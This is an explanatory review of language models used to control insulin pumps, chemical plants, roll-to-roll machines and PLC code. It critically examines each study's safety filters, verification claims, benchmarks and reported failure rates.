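Sarkar tested the system on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents for 100 simulated days each. The patients ate 180 g of carbohydrate a day at random times. The clinical baseline in the table is a conventional regime in which the patient announces each meal 20 minutes ahead and makes realistic mistakes in counting carbohydrate. A failure means glucose went below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

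| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: failures | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical baseline, with meal announcements | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement-learning expert | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| LLM-T1D with Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 1.70% | 64.1% | 1.60% |
| LLM-T1D with Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

The Llama version kept adults in range for longer than any other controller, and it failed less often than the expert it learned from. But in adults it failed more than four times as often as the clinical baseline. In adolescents, the baseline never failed and kept patients in range for longer than the Llama version did.

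The baseline had an advantage because it was given information about the meals in advance. It is unclear how much meal information the language models received. The paper's table lists none, but all four worked examples of LLM-T1D's decisions mention the time since the last meal.

The failure rates are hard to interpret for another reason. With 10 patients and 100 days each, every failed day would add 0.1 percentage points, so a rate of 1.48 or 2.79 per cent cannot be a share of those 1,000 days. The Llama version's rate for adults would be unacceptable in a medical device whether the rates are shares of days from a larger set of runs or shares of time. In the first case, an adult would have a catastrophic day about every two months. In the second, an adult would spend an average of 23 minutes a day below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

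In a note under the table, Sarkar describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites the 2024 paper that introduced the expert's design. The note does not specify whether Sarkar ran the expert and the baseline on the same simulated days or took their figures from that paper. If the figures came from elsewhere, differences in the test days could account for some of the gaps between controllers.

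The same note calls the Llama version's improvements over the expert statistically significant. That is doubtful for time in range in adolescents, where the improvement is 0.6 percentage points and the results have a standard deviation of more than 13 points. Even if all 1,000 days were independent, a rough calculation shows that chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. The days aren't independent, because a hundred days with one virtual patient mostly provide information about that patient.

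### Testing the claim of formal verification

The abstract claims formal verification, but the paper contains no theorem or proof. It cites a 2017 verification of a different insulin infusion model but provides no comparable verification of its own rules.

A simple example shows that the two rules do not form an invariant set for the simplified patient, whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. Suppose glucose is 90 and steady, no insulin is active, and the model proposes 3 units. The lockout doesn't apply because glucose isn't falling. The cap doesn't apply either, unless it is below 3 units. The forecast is

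$$90 - 50 \times 3 = -60,$$

so the filter has passed a lethal dose. To keep this patient above 70 mg/dL, the cap would have to be 0.4 units. Sarkar does not publish a value for the cap, but the sample prompt in the paper shows a patient with 2.5 active units.

The simulations don't make up for the missing proof. LLM-T1D sends every dose through the filter, so the failures in the table presumably happened with the filter running. If any involved low blood sugar, even the weakest of the three claims, that no dangerous command reaches the actuator, does not hold. If they all involved high blood sugar, the filter could not have prevented them, because it can only reduce a dose.

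Sarkar also doesn't report a run without the filter. The introduction says the paper analyses the "safety-intervention rate", but the results don't include it. Readers therefore can't tell why the language models failed less often than the expert. Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smooths out the expert's extreme decisions. A simpler explanation is that the filter blocked the models' extreme decisions. Running the expert with the filter and the language models without it would show which is right.

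Underdosing is the larger everyday problem, and the filter does not prevent it. With the Llama version, the virtual adolescents' glucose was out of range for an average of 8.6 hours a day, and their high-glucose risk score was 13.5, compared with 8.5 under the clinical baseline. Most of the errors behind these results are class 4, meaning commands that are safe but wrong for the situation. Sarkar describes the work as a pre-clinical simulation study, not as evidence of clinical readiness, which is a fairer summary than the abstract gives.

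### Models without special training

In *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?*, Luo and Zhu (2025) tested whether distillation is necessary. They gave glucose and insulin histories to ordinary Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and asked every 15 minutes for an insulin rate between 0 and 9 units an hour. That range was the only limit on the dose. They ran the test on four simulated adults, four adolescents and four children in SimGlucose, an open-source simulator based on UVA/Padova. Each patient had twenty 16-hour runs, which ended early if glucose fell below 40 or rose above 500 mg/dL.

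The baselines were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning for insulin delivery. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines survival and glucose control, the best of these scored 66.1 overall, while Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 62.8. Most of the language models did better than the reinforcement-learning network on adults, whose glucose is the most stable, but none did better on adolescents or children. Language models with 70 billion parameters did no better than those with 7 billion.

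Asking the Qwen models to reason step by step made them give more insulin. This sometimes increased time in range, but it also caused more severe lows and ended more runs early, especially with the smaller models. In one example, a nine-year-old had a glucose of 164 mg/dL and no earlier insulin. Luo and Zhu calculated that the right correction was about 2.4 units. The 7-billion-parameter model calculated a correction of more than 30 units, converted this to a rate of more than 130 units an hour, and then answered "5".

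At 5 units an hour, the pump delivers 1.25 units before the next decision. That looks reasonable, so a filter that checks only the final number would accept it. But the model reached that rate by reducing an absurd result because the prompt set an upper limit, and nothing in its reasoning ensures that its next answer will be as harmless.

A later decision for the same child shows how errors accumulate. The child had eaten and received several insulin doses, and their glucose was in range and falling. The model overestimated the child's daily insulin requirement almost sixfold and recommended 2.84 units an hour without accounting for the insulin already given. A larger, 72-billion-parameter model estimated the requirement much better, but it still raised the rate from 2.5 to 3 units an hour in response to a brief rise in glucose. Each command is small, so only a filter that tracks insulin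 on board could detect the danger of a series of them.

These models date from 2024, and current models are much better at arithmetic. The results still show that a model can reach a plausible dose through nonsensical reasoning.

### A language model as adviser

*Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, which Lops, Ramdan and colleagues presented at the European Control Conference in July 2026, gives the language model a less direct role. A small reinforcement-learning agent chooses the insulin rate every three minutes, and Falcon-RW-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, suggests a dose. When the agent is confident and the two outputs nearly match, the system uses the agent's choice. When the agent is very uncertain, the system gives the language model's suggestion 60 per cent of the weight. In all other cases, it averages the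 two.

Across ten virtual adults with 20 simulated days each, the combination produced better average results than either the agent alone or a conventional controller.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Insulin per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with language model | 86.0% | 2.4% | 56.9 units |
| Agent alone | 71.8% | 5.3% | 49.6 units |
| Conventional controller | 59.2% | 22.7% | 20.7 units |

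The agent had the same safety filter in both versions, so this comparison shows the language model's contribution more clearly than Sarkar's does. Lops and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the extra insulin. The average also hides large differences between patients. Time below 70 rose in three of the ten adults, and in one it rose from 0.3 to 11.3 per cent, or about 2.7 hours a day.

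The conventional controller is a weak benchmark because it used the simulator's default settings. Its figures are also puzzling. On the same patients and meals, it produced almost the same average glucose as the combined system with little more than a third of the insulin, and the paper doesn't explain how.

It is also doubtful that the language model supplied much clinical knowledge. Lops and colleagues trained it on artificial doses from the formula

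$$\text{dose} = 0.05\,(g - 100) + \text{random noise},$$

with negative results set to zero. The model also sees the carbohydrate in a meal and the time of day, but neither affects the dose it learned to give. A pocket calculator could evaluate this formula without a language model. The paper reports no test with the formula in the model's place, so the improvement may come from mixing in a simple rule.

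The filter's rules are more detailed than LLM-T1D's. It stops insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL, allows at most 0.02 units a minute between 90 and 110, and allows up to 2 units a minute above that. The rate may change by at most 0.03 units a minute from one step to the next. After an episode of low glucose, the maximum stays at 0.1 units a minute for half an hour.

None of these rules limits insulin on board. If glucose stays above 110 for half an hour, the rate can climb from zero to 0.3 units a minute in ten steps, which delivers

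$$3 \times (0.03 + 0.06 + \dots + 0.30) = 4.95 \text{ units}.$$

That much insulin is enough to lower the simplified patient's glucose by almost 250 mg/dL. By the time the reading drops below 90 mg/dL, most of the insulin may not have taken effect yet. This is the class 5 error, a harmful sequence of individually admissible commands.

Two of the published rules also contradict each other. If the pump is running at 0.3 units a minute when glucose drops below 90, one rule requires an immediate stop and another forbids any change greater than 0.03. Presumably the stop takes priority in the software, but the paper doesn't specify this. If the limit on changes took priority, the pump would deliver another 4 units while it slowed down. Software that checks a set of formulas for consistency would find this conflict at once.

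Lops and colleagues report that the low-glucose rule worked as intended almost every time it activated. Like the four-legged robot tests, this result shows only that the software follows its rule. Lops and colleagues leave formal verification of the filter to future work, and propose using reachable sets or control barrier functions to do it.

### Reading the dose from three words

The most unusual design is in the preprint *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Real-Time Fuzzy Insulin Control in Type I Diabetes* (2026). A program describes each glucose reading as a blend of three terms, "hypoglycemia", "in range" and "hyperglycemia", and feeds the blend directly into TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The controller then calculates a dose from the probabilities the model assigns to three possible next words, "zero", "low" and "high", rather than from a written answer.

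This method, called fuzzy control, eliminates some errors by construction. Malformed replies can't occur because the method doesn't parse a reply. The dose is a weighted average of doses within the permitted range, so it can't exceed a fixed maximum. But every word keeps some probability, so the average is never exactly zero, even when glucose is low. Although the amount may be negligible, a separate rule that stops the pump would be safer. The preprint describes no such rule and lists additional safety constraints as future work.

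The training is more direct than Sarkar's. A program simulates the effect of each dose on several virtual patients and adjusts TinyLlama to reduce the error for whichever patient is furthest from the target, rather than training it to imitate an expert. The final test uses the UVA/Padova simulator, a different model of the body from the one used in training. This is a strength, because a controller that had only learned the quirks of one simulator would probably do badly in another.

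However, the test covered only ten virtual adults and a single 31-hour scenario with three identical meals of 40 g of carbohydrate. The headline figure of 97 per cent time in range comes from an eleventh patient with average characteristics. The ten adults spent between 60 and 100 per cent of the time in range, with a mean of 92, and none had a glucose level below 50 mg/dL. These figures use a stricter range of 90 to 180 mg/dL, but the patients ate a third less carbohydrate than Sarkar's, so the two studies' results aren't comparable.

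The test also removed the problem of delay. The language model ran on a server, and the simulator waited for each reply before continuing.

### GlucOS: proofs about the code around a predictor

GlucOS comes closest to the arrangement in Sarkar's abstract, although it does not use a language model to control the pump. It is an iPhone app that connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and lets the user choose any program to predict the dose. In the published tests, the predictor is a neural network that anticipates meals. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that it may be wrong or malicious.

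The protection relies on a second, simpler controller that reacts only to measured glucose and insulin already given. Every five minutes, both controllers propose an insulin rate for the next half hour. The app then adds up the differences between the predictor's doses and the simple controller's over the past three hours. The predictor's total may exceed the simple controller's by as much background insulin as the patient needs in three hours. Once the predictor reaches this limit, the app restricts its dose to stay within it.

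The limit is based on the idea that all correct dosing methods deliver about the same total insulin over a long enough period and differ mainly in timing, because the total depends on food and on the glucose the body produces. If the predictor doses for a meal that never comes, the body's own glucose production gradually uses up the extra insulin.

This bounds the error but does not prevent every low. Suppose the simplified patient needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, so the allowance is 3 units. Glucose is 90, and the predictor wrongly delivers all 3 units at once. The simple controller then stops the background insulin, and the body's production raises glucose by 50 mg/dL an hour. After three hours, the two effects cancel out and glucose is back at 90. But if 2 of the units act in the first hour and a half, glucose at that point is

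$$90 + 50 \times 1.5 - 50 \times 2 = 65 .$$

Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction may lead to low glucose and claim only that the allowance limits the damage.

Formal verification covered four components: the code for single doses, the code for continuous delivery, the code that limits the predictor, and a check on the patient's response to insulin. The proofs cover 31 properties in 8 functions, including that at least 4.2 minutes pass between single doses and that insulin on board includes the continuous delivery. The code that limits doses is manageable to verify because it is only 25 lines long, compared with about 5,100 for the whole core of the app.

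Verification uncovered nine bugs. Seven of them involved invalid commands, such as a negative dose or a delivery that stops before it starts. The bugs were in places like the user settings, which the team had expected to be less of a problem, and not in the main dosing algorithms.

The proofs apply to a translation of the app's code, not to the code that runs on the phone. The app is written in Swift, which the verification software can't process, so the team rewrote the relevant functions by hand, line by line, in Dafny, a language designed for proofs. They ran the same tests on both versions, but if the tests missed a translation mistake, the proof would hold only for the Dafny version.

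The fourth component addresses changes in the patient, which most of the filters in earlier sections can only cover with a wider margin. It compares the expected change in glucose over half an hour with the measured one, and stops insulin if glucose has fallen over 30 mg/dL more than expected. The proof distinguishes true glucose from the sensor reading and assumes that they differ by at most 10 per cent. If the code's check passes, the true values also meet the 30 mg/dL limit. (One sentence in the paper reverses this implication, but the formula supports only this direction.)

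With the allowance for sensor error, two consecutive readings of 150 mg/dL could conceal a fall from 165 to 135, which uses up the whole 30 mg/dL. The check can therefore stop insulin at steady readings above 150, just when the patient may need more. If the problem lasts more than two hours, the app alerts the user and hands over control.

### Attacks in simulation, and seven users

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the allowance on 21 virtual patients. They first measured how much it interferes with a good predictor, the experiment missing from Sarkar's paper. The table gives time in range.

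| Virtual patients | Simple controller alone | Predictor alone | Predictor with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

The team then multiplied every dose the predictor proposed by ten. Without the allowance, all the virtual patients had low glucose the entire time, which would have killed them. With it, they spent 78.2 per cent of the time in range. This is strong evidence that the allowance protects against gross overdoses. But a crude attack uses up the allowance straight away, whereas a careful attacker would save it until glucose was close to 70. The team acknowledges that attacks can be subtle but tested only extreme ones. The time-in-range figure also doesn't show how much of the remaining 22 per cent was spent with low glucose.

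The GlucOS paper reports similar protection against a predictor that gives too little insulin, which a filter that only removes insulin can't provide. GlucOS can add insulin because it contains a second controller with its own estimate of the right dose, so it covers part of the stronger claim that no wrong command is executed. However, this leaves the predictor less to contribute. Averaged over all patients, the simple controller reached 82.5 per cent on its own, and the predictor with its allowance raised that to 86.8.

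The 2024 version of the paper also describes a check on the software that translates commands for the pump. If that software sent a single 3-unit dose twice, the patient would receive 6 units. The team attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the software to add, drop and change commands. The check caught every alteration.

Seven people have used GlucOS in daily life, but for six of them it only warned of approaching low glucose and didn't control their insulin. Over two months, these six, all students, reduced their time below 70 mg/dL from an average of 2.7 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and each of them improved. There was no comparison group.

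The seventh person, called Bob in the paper, has used the full system since November 2023. In the one week reported with the predictor active, his time in range was 97.2 per cent, compared with 96.3 before, and he had no low glucose. He was already doing very well, and one week is too short to estimate the rate of a rare event. According to the abstract, GlucOS maintains safety "even under attack conditions", but no attack took place while a person was wearing the pump.

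Bob's records are more informative about how the parts work together. Over a week, the predictor's and the simple controller's commands agreed 33.0 per cent of the time, the predictor's command went through 39.9 per cent of the time, and the simple controller's command replaced it the remaining 27.1 per cent, even though the predictor was well behaved. Over 90 days, the check on his response to insulin failed 9 per cent of the time. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes. In the week the team examined with him, exercise caused all five episodes that lasted half an hour or more.

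A full cycle took 4.3 seconds on average, of which the safety code took 0.019, so timing was not a serious obstacle. But only 96.5 per cent of cycles finished successfully. About ten a day failed, most often because the phone couldn't reach the pump. The app's commands set the insulin rate for only 30 minutes, so an old command can't stay in force indefinitely.

A language model could replace the predictor without affecting the proofs. The design is harder to transfer to other medical devices. A person with diabetes can usually go without insulin for an hour, so GlucOS can respond to an unexpected change by stopping the pump. A patient who can't breathe unaided needs the ventilator to keep running, and a patient in surgery needs the anaesthetic to continue. Devices for these patients would need a verified fallback controller that keeps treatment going, and the insulin pump results provide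 no evidence about such a controller.

### When nobody mentions the earlier dose

Some people already use general-purpose chatbots for diabetes advice, with no filter to check the answer before they inject insulin. Two doses that are each safe alone can together cause dangerously low glucose, as with the pump that received two replies to one request. Healey, Lee and colleagues tested how current models handle this danger in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, a preprint from November 2026. They wrote 120 questions in which a parent reports that a child with type 1 diabetes has a glucose level between 250 and 400 mg/dL and asks what to do immediately. They counted a potential safety failure if the model recommended an immediate dose of insulin without clearly warning that insulin from an earlier dose might still be active.

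Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest failure rate of the models, at 34.2 per cent. The team also tested the ordinary chat interfaces on 50 of the questions, and there Claude failed 58 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 98 per cent. The team used another language model, GPT-5.5, to grade the answers, and its grades closely matched a human reviewer's on a sample of 200.

When the question mentioned a recent meal or dose, the models were less likely to recommend insulin straight away, and failures became very rare. The models can evidently account for insulin on board, but they often don't ask about it when the question omits it. This is reassuring for a controller like LLM-T1D, where conventional code writes the insulin on board into every prompt. But if a parent gives an extra dose with a syringe, the pump has no record of it, so both the prompt and the filter's calculation are wrong.

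The study measured the advice given and did not measure harm to patients. Its questions were artificial, and a child's care plan may tell the parent how long to wait between doses. Healey and colleagues conclude that systems for patients should verify recent insulin doses before recommending a correction dose.

Clinical trials of language models in diabetes care have barely begun. Kishore and Navaneethan found no completed randomised evaluation. They list one registered trial, which had not started recruiting as of August 2026, of a tool that uses a language model to help coordinate care for diabetes, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. They do not mention the tool controlling an insulin pump.

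## Process plants and machinery: the evidence so far

An insulin pump can usually stop for an hour without harm, but stopping a chemical plant loses production and is risky, because many accidents happen while a plant is stopping or restarting. Ordinary feedback loops keep a plant steady only under the conditions engineers designed them for. When equipment degrades or an unexpected disturbance occurs, human operators have to find and correct the cause before an interlock (an independent protective device) shuts the plant down.

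In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), Khalid Alhazmi had a language model manage abnormal situations in a simulated plant. Alhazmi, the sole author, works at the technology centre of SABIC, a Saudi chemical manufacturer, and declares no funding or competing interests.

### A supervisor with a short list of actions

The simulated plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 benchmark based on a real chemical process. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator and a stripper (a column that cleans the product), with 41 measurements and 12 actuator settings. The plant is unstable without control. Interlocks shut it down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if any of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

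Conventional loops adjust the actuators every 36 seconds. The published control scheme for this plant also has two protective components. Composition trims correct the mix of reactants and keep the product on grade, and override loops cut production as the plant nears a limit. Alhazmi switches both off in his baseline and on in the engineered controller he uses for comparison. The language model starts with the baseline and can switch on either component but cannot switch it off again.

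This is the supervisory arrangement that Du and Chan recommend. Conventional software calls the model when an alarm sounds and also every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. It sends a summary of the plant's state, including the distance to each limit and the time left at the current trend. The model can try out actions in a simulator before it replies. It then names a cause from a list of 12 labels and picks one action:

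- change one of nine targets for the conventional loops;
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops;
- run one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by 25 or 50 per cent in stages;
- do nothing;
- shut the plant down in an orderly way.

The model has no command for moving a valve directly. Static checks limit the range and size of each change, the time between changes to the same target, and the number of actions per run. Changes to targets and activations of protective components also go through a six-hour shadow simulation. The filter runs the simulation twice, once with the proposed action and once without it. If $T_a$ is the predicted time to a trip with the action and $T_0$ the time without it, both in hours, the filter rejects the action when

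$$T_a \leq 6 \quad\text{and}\quad T_a < T_0 - 0.1 .$$

It also rejects an action that would take the safety margin for pressure or temperature below a set floor and leave it lower than inaction would. After a rejection, the model receives the reasons and can revise its proposal once.

Alhazmi calls this interface "programmatically verified" in his abstract. In the terms used for the water tank, it is a runtime check without a proof, and he states that he claims no formal guarantee. The tests also leave out one timing problem, the model's delay in replying, because an accepted action takes effect after three simulated minutes however long the model really took.

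### Thirty-nine runs out of thirty-nine

The benchmark has 13 scenarios. In five, the baseline can handle the disturbance without help. In another five, the disturbance makes the baseline trip. The remaining three change the required product grade in a way the baseline cannot follow. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs per controller. A run counts as a success if the plant operates for 48 hours without a trip or shutdown.

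| Controller | Successful runs (of 39) | Runs with a correct diagnosis | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | – | – |
| Engineered controller | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 84.6% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82.1% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 76.9% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74.4% | $0.07 |

The main model, Sonnet-5 at high effort, had no special training for the plant and saw no worked examples. It matched the engineered controller on this measure, as did DeepSeek at a small fraction of the cost. The gap to the baseline is less informative, because Alhazmi chose disturbances in advance that were severe enough to trip the baseline in all 15 runs of the second group. He also checked that the engineered controller would survive them, so every run was known to be recoverable.

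Sonnet-5 kept the plant safe partly by running it more gently. In the 15 runs that tripped the baseline, reactor pressure peaked at an average of 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 kPa under the engineered controller, but Sonnet-5 also fed about 19 per cent less of one reactant into the plant. Alhazmi attributes this to a default that puts safety margin ahead of throughput, and suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the danger passes.

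The success measure does not cover product quality. In one scenario, the required share of a product component drops from 54 to 40 per cent. Sonnet-5 at first did nothing in any of the three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target, no better than with the baseline. This is a class 4 error, a safe command that is wrong for the situation, but all three runs still counted as successes.

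The cause was the summary, which listed the target and the measured value but not the difference between them. When Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the grade in all nine grade-change runs, and the average offset fell from 4.8 to 0.3 percentage points. But he tested the new summary on the same nine runs that had exposed the problem, so it is hard to know what else a summary might need in untested situations.

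### The same result without the checks

Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs with Sonnet-5 at high effort, first without the shadow simulation and then without any checks on its proposals, to test whether the results depended on the filter rejecting bad proposals until an acceptable one came along. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 runs both times.

The reason is in the records of the original runs. The shadow simulation never rejected anything, and the static checks rejected three proposals, all at a limit or barely beyond it. With the filter off, the plant received those three proposals unchanged and still finished its runs safely.

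Alhazmi concludes that the performance came from the model's own decisions and did not depend on the filter, which is an independent layer of protection. He adds that the results contradict the view that language models are too erratic for safety-critical control. The first conclusion is well supported for this model on this benchmark, but the second is a larger inference because he sampled the model only once for each combination of scenario and noise.

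The same numbers can also be read as a weak test of the filter. The model was reliable in these runs and proposed almost nothing dangerous, so the runs provide very little evidence about how well the filter would block dangerous proposals from an unreliable model.

A better test would supply bad proposals on purpose, as the GlucOS team did when it multiplied every insulin dose by ten. GLM-5.2 would also have been more informative to compare with and without the filter than Sonnet-5, because the static checks rejected 27 of GLM-5.2's proposals and it tripped the plant twice even with the filter on. Alhazmi reports no run of GLM-5.2 without the filter, so the effect of those 27 rejections is unknown.

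"Without any checks" also overstates what he removed. The model still had to choose from the list of permitted actions, and it could still try them in the simulator first. The list alone rules out many of the worst errors, such as closing a cooling valve, and no run tested the model without it.

### Three trips through admissible actions

Across the four model configurations, three of 156 runs ended in a trip. The filter had admitted every action that led to them.

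Sonnet-5 at low effort caused one of the trips through a misdiagnosis. The mix of reactants had shifted while the plant was running at high production, but the model diagnosed a sticking valve. It switched on the override loops and changed the targets repeatedly. The shift persisted, the stripper filled up, and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. At high effort, in the same scenario with the same noise, the model identified the shift in reactants and switched on the composition trims. It also cut production in stages, because it predicted that the trims would disturb the vessel levels for a while. Alhazmi presents this comparison as a single case with a plausible mechanism, not as a measurement of the benefit of extra reasoning.

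GLM-5.2 caused another trip by intervening when no action was needed. The feed composition was varying randomly, which the baseline handles without help, and reactor pressure was normal. The model diagnosed a combination of faults, switched on both protective components, cut production and moved several targets. The stripper ran empty after 16.5 hours.

In the remaining case, GLM-5.2 started well by recognising a change in composition and switching on the trims. It then dropped this correct diagnosis in favour of a loss of feed that hadn't happened, and its corrections for the imaginary fault overfilled the stripper. In the classes from the first section, the invented fault is a class 6 error, and the resulting trip belongs to class 5, a harmful sequence of individually admissible actions.

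The shadow simulation missed these sequences for several reasons. It looks only six hours ahead, and it tests one action at a time. An invented example shows how trouble can build up under such a test. Suppose a vessel is half full and the plant trips when it is empty. The model makes a change that lowers the level by 4 percentage points an hour. The simulation predicts

$$50 - 6 \times 4 = 26$$

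per cent after six hours, so the change passes. Two hours later the level is 42 per cent, and the model makes another change that speeds up the fall to 6 points an hour. The prediction is now

$$42 - 6 \times 6 = 6$$

per cent, so this change passes too. After two more hours the level is 30 per cent, and the vessel will be empty in five hours if nobody acts. From then on, the comparison with inaction offers little protection. Doing nothing is always allowed, and so is any action that does not bring the trip forward by more than six minutes. A filter based on an invariant set would have required each change to leave a safe way to continue.

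The simulator also has only a standard model of the plant and an estimate of the current disturbance, so it can predict that an action is safe when the real plant will behave differently. Alhazmi reports that this happened in the longer failures. He expects the problem to persist in practice, because an operator's simulator has the same limitation.

The rules themselves also have a gap, because they set minimum safety margins for pressure and temperature but not for level. In all three trips, the stripper's level crossed its limit. A change that brought a level closer to its limit would therefore pass, as long as the simulation predicted no trip within six hours.

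The models intervened needlessly far more often than the single trip suggests. Across the four configurations, 60 runs were designed so that the right decision was to leave the plant alone. In 42 of these (70 per cent), the model took at least one action that passed the checks. The plant survived 41 of the 42, but similar actions could cause many more trips on a less tolerant plant.

In all three failures, the simulated interlock shut the plant down before anything worse happened. Alhazmi's design leaves the interlocks in place beneath the model, and neither the model nor the filter can override them. But the simulated interlocks respond to the plant's true state, while real ones depend on sensors.

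### A rule table that did as well

Alhazmi also compared the language model with a fixed table of rules he wrote based on ordinary alarm practice. The table cuts production when pressure becomes critical, switches on the protective components when alarms persist, and adjusts the matching target when a level alarm sounds. It received the same summary as the model and had the same list of actions and filter. It kept the plant within its limits as well as the model did, which changes the meaning of the headline result.

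Alhazmi acknowledges that switching on the components the baseline leaves off is enough to solve the dangerous scenarios, so the benchmark doesn't require a language model. A harder test would include situations for which engineers have prepared no component or procedure, but the benchmark has none.

In his account, the two differ in diagnosis. In the 15 runs that tripped the baseline, Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the right cause every time, while the rule table did so in only 2. A correct diagnosis helps the maintenance crew know where to look, and the misdiagnosed valve suggests that it can also matter for safety.

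But the comparison flatters the model. The rules react to alarms and make no real attempt at diagnosis, so a low score was to be expected. The scoring is also generous, because a run counts as correct if any of the model's diagnoses matches the cause, even if it later changes its mind. A run allows up to 12 diagnoses, and each scenario has one or two correct labels out of 12. Someone who guessed at random 12 times would include a correct label with probability

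$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{12} \approx 0.65 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{12}\right)^{12} \approx 0.89 ,$$

depending on whether one label is correct or two. Sonnet-5's 15 out of 15 is still impressive, but a score based on the final diagnosis alone would say more about what an operator could rely on. Alhazmi notes that this score is consistently lower, because the models often report other causes before the right one.

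### Tuning a roll-to-roll machine

A language model can also supervise a machine by adjusting its controller instead of the controller's targets. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to machines that pass a long strip of film or foil over rollers to print or coat it. The strip wrinkles or tears if its tension is wrong, and the tension depends on the speed of every roller. Engineers normally tune these machines' controllers by hand.

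In this framework, several language-model agents together estimate the machine's properties from data, choose and tune a controller in simulation, and then adjust its settings based on how it performs on the machine. A conventional controller runs the rollers throughout. The agents work between trials, so a slow reply does no harm.

Each new set of controller settings has to pass a simulation gate with three conditions:

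1. The motors stay within their limits for torque and for how fast the torque changes.
2. A combined score for accuracy, overshoot and settling time is better than with the current settings.
3. The worst deviation from the target stays within a tolerance when the machine's properties vary over a given range.

The third condition goes further than Alhazmi's shadow simulation, which assumes a single version of the plant. This condition resembles the reachable sets from earlier sections, but Li and colleagues present it as a simulation test and don't prove that it covers every case.

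In the first test, two rounds of adjustment cut the average tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons (55.7 per cent). In the second, where the strip suddenly runs ten times faster, three rounds cut it from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons (82.4 per cent). The abstract describes the second percentage as an improvement in velocity tracking, but it too measures the reduction in tension error. Both percentages are relative to the framework's own first attempt. The final controller's error was 35.4 per cent lower than a standard predictive controller's in the first test and 70.9 per cent lower in the second. The predictive controller apparently was not adjusted in this way, so part of its larger error may be due to a lack of tuning.

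The abstract also describes validation "with a lab-scale R2R system", but the "real system" in the experiments is a second simulation with different properties. Li and colleagues list tests on physical hardware as future work.

Their two simulations show how misleading a gate's plant model can be. The friction coefficient is 10 in the gate's model and 15 in the simulation that stands in for the real machine, where random disturbances are also five times as strong. The first controller was designed using the gate's model and had an average error of 0.38 newtons there, but 2.36 newtons on the stand-in. The gate uses the same model to check every later change, so it could admit settings that are worse for the real machine, and its second condition could reject settings that are better.

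In both tests, the adjustments the gate admitted improved performance despite this mismatch. Li and colleagues don't report how many proposals the gate rejected, or what would have happened without it, so the gate's contribution is as hard to judge as that of Alhazmi's filter. In a caption, they promise "zero unsafe deployments", but two tests are far too few to support that.

### Code that software checks before loading

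Most factory machines run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read their sensors, run a program and set their outputs many times a second. A language model can write that program in advance, so engineers can check it before loading it onto the controller.

*LLM4PLC* (2024) describes an early system of this kind. A compiler and a model checker examine the generated code and return errors to the language model, while a user guides the process. According to the paper, this raised the rate of successful generation from 47 to 72 per cent, and experts' ratings of the code rose from 3.0 to 7.2 out of 10.

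*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a team of language-model agents to automate the cycle of writing the code, compiling it and checking it against formal properties. It also provides a benchmark of 117 programming tasks.

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark to compare several methods across seven language models. Its own system passed 72.6 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 63.9 per cent for Agents4PLC and 55.3 per cent for the models without special tools. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC passed 82.1 per cent.

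A program counts as a "verified pass" in these figures if a model checker can prove at least 80 per cent of the properties for its task. The benchmark has 607 properties, about five per task, so a typical program can pass with one property violated. That property might be the one that keeps a worker's hand out of a press, so a pass rate that required every property would be more relevant to safety.

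The properties were also unreliable. When PLC engineers reviewed the original tasks, they found faulty properties in 43 of the 117. Some contained wrong constants or contradicted each other, and some were tautologies, which are true of any program. Tu and colleagues revised 53 tasks before running their comparison. The problem of wrong specifications had thus also affected a benchmark that researchers were using to measure verification.

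Factory programs use timers constantly, for example to keep a fan running for a minute after a burner goes out. Tu and colleagues separately tested 32 generated programs with timers, and the model checker could neither prove nor refute any of their 174 properties. Undecided properties count as failures, so the pass rates understate the quality of some programs, but an engineer who needs a proof about a program like these cannot get one from this tool.

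While developing a program, SemaPLC has the language model review the code against the requirements, compiles the code, and then runs it with artificial inputs to see whether the outputs are right. It does not use the model checker during development. If the language model edits the code, all earlier test results no longer count and the checks start again. This prevents the common mistake of testing one version and delivering another.

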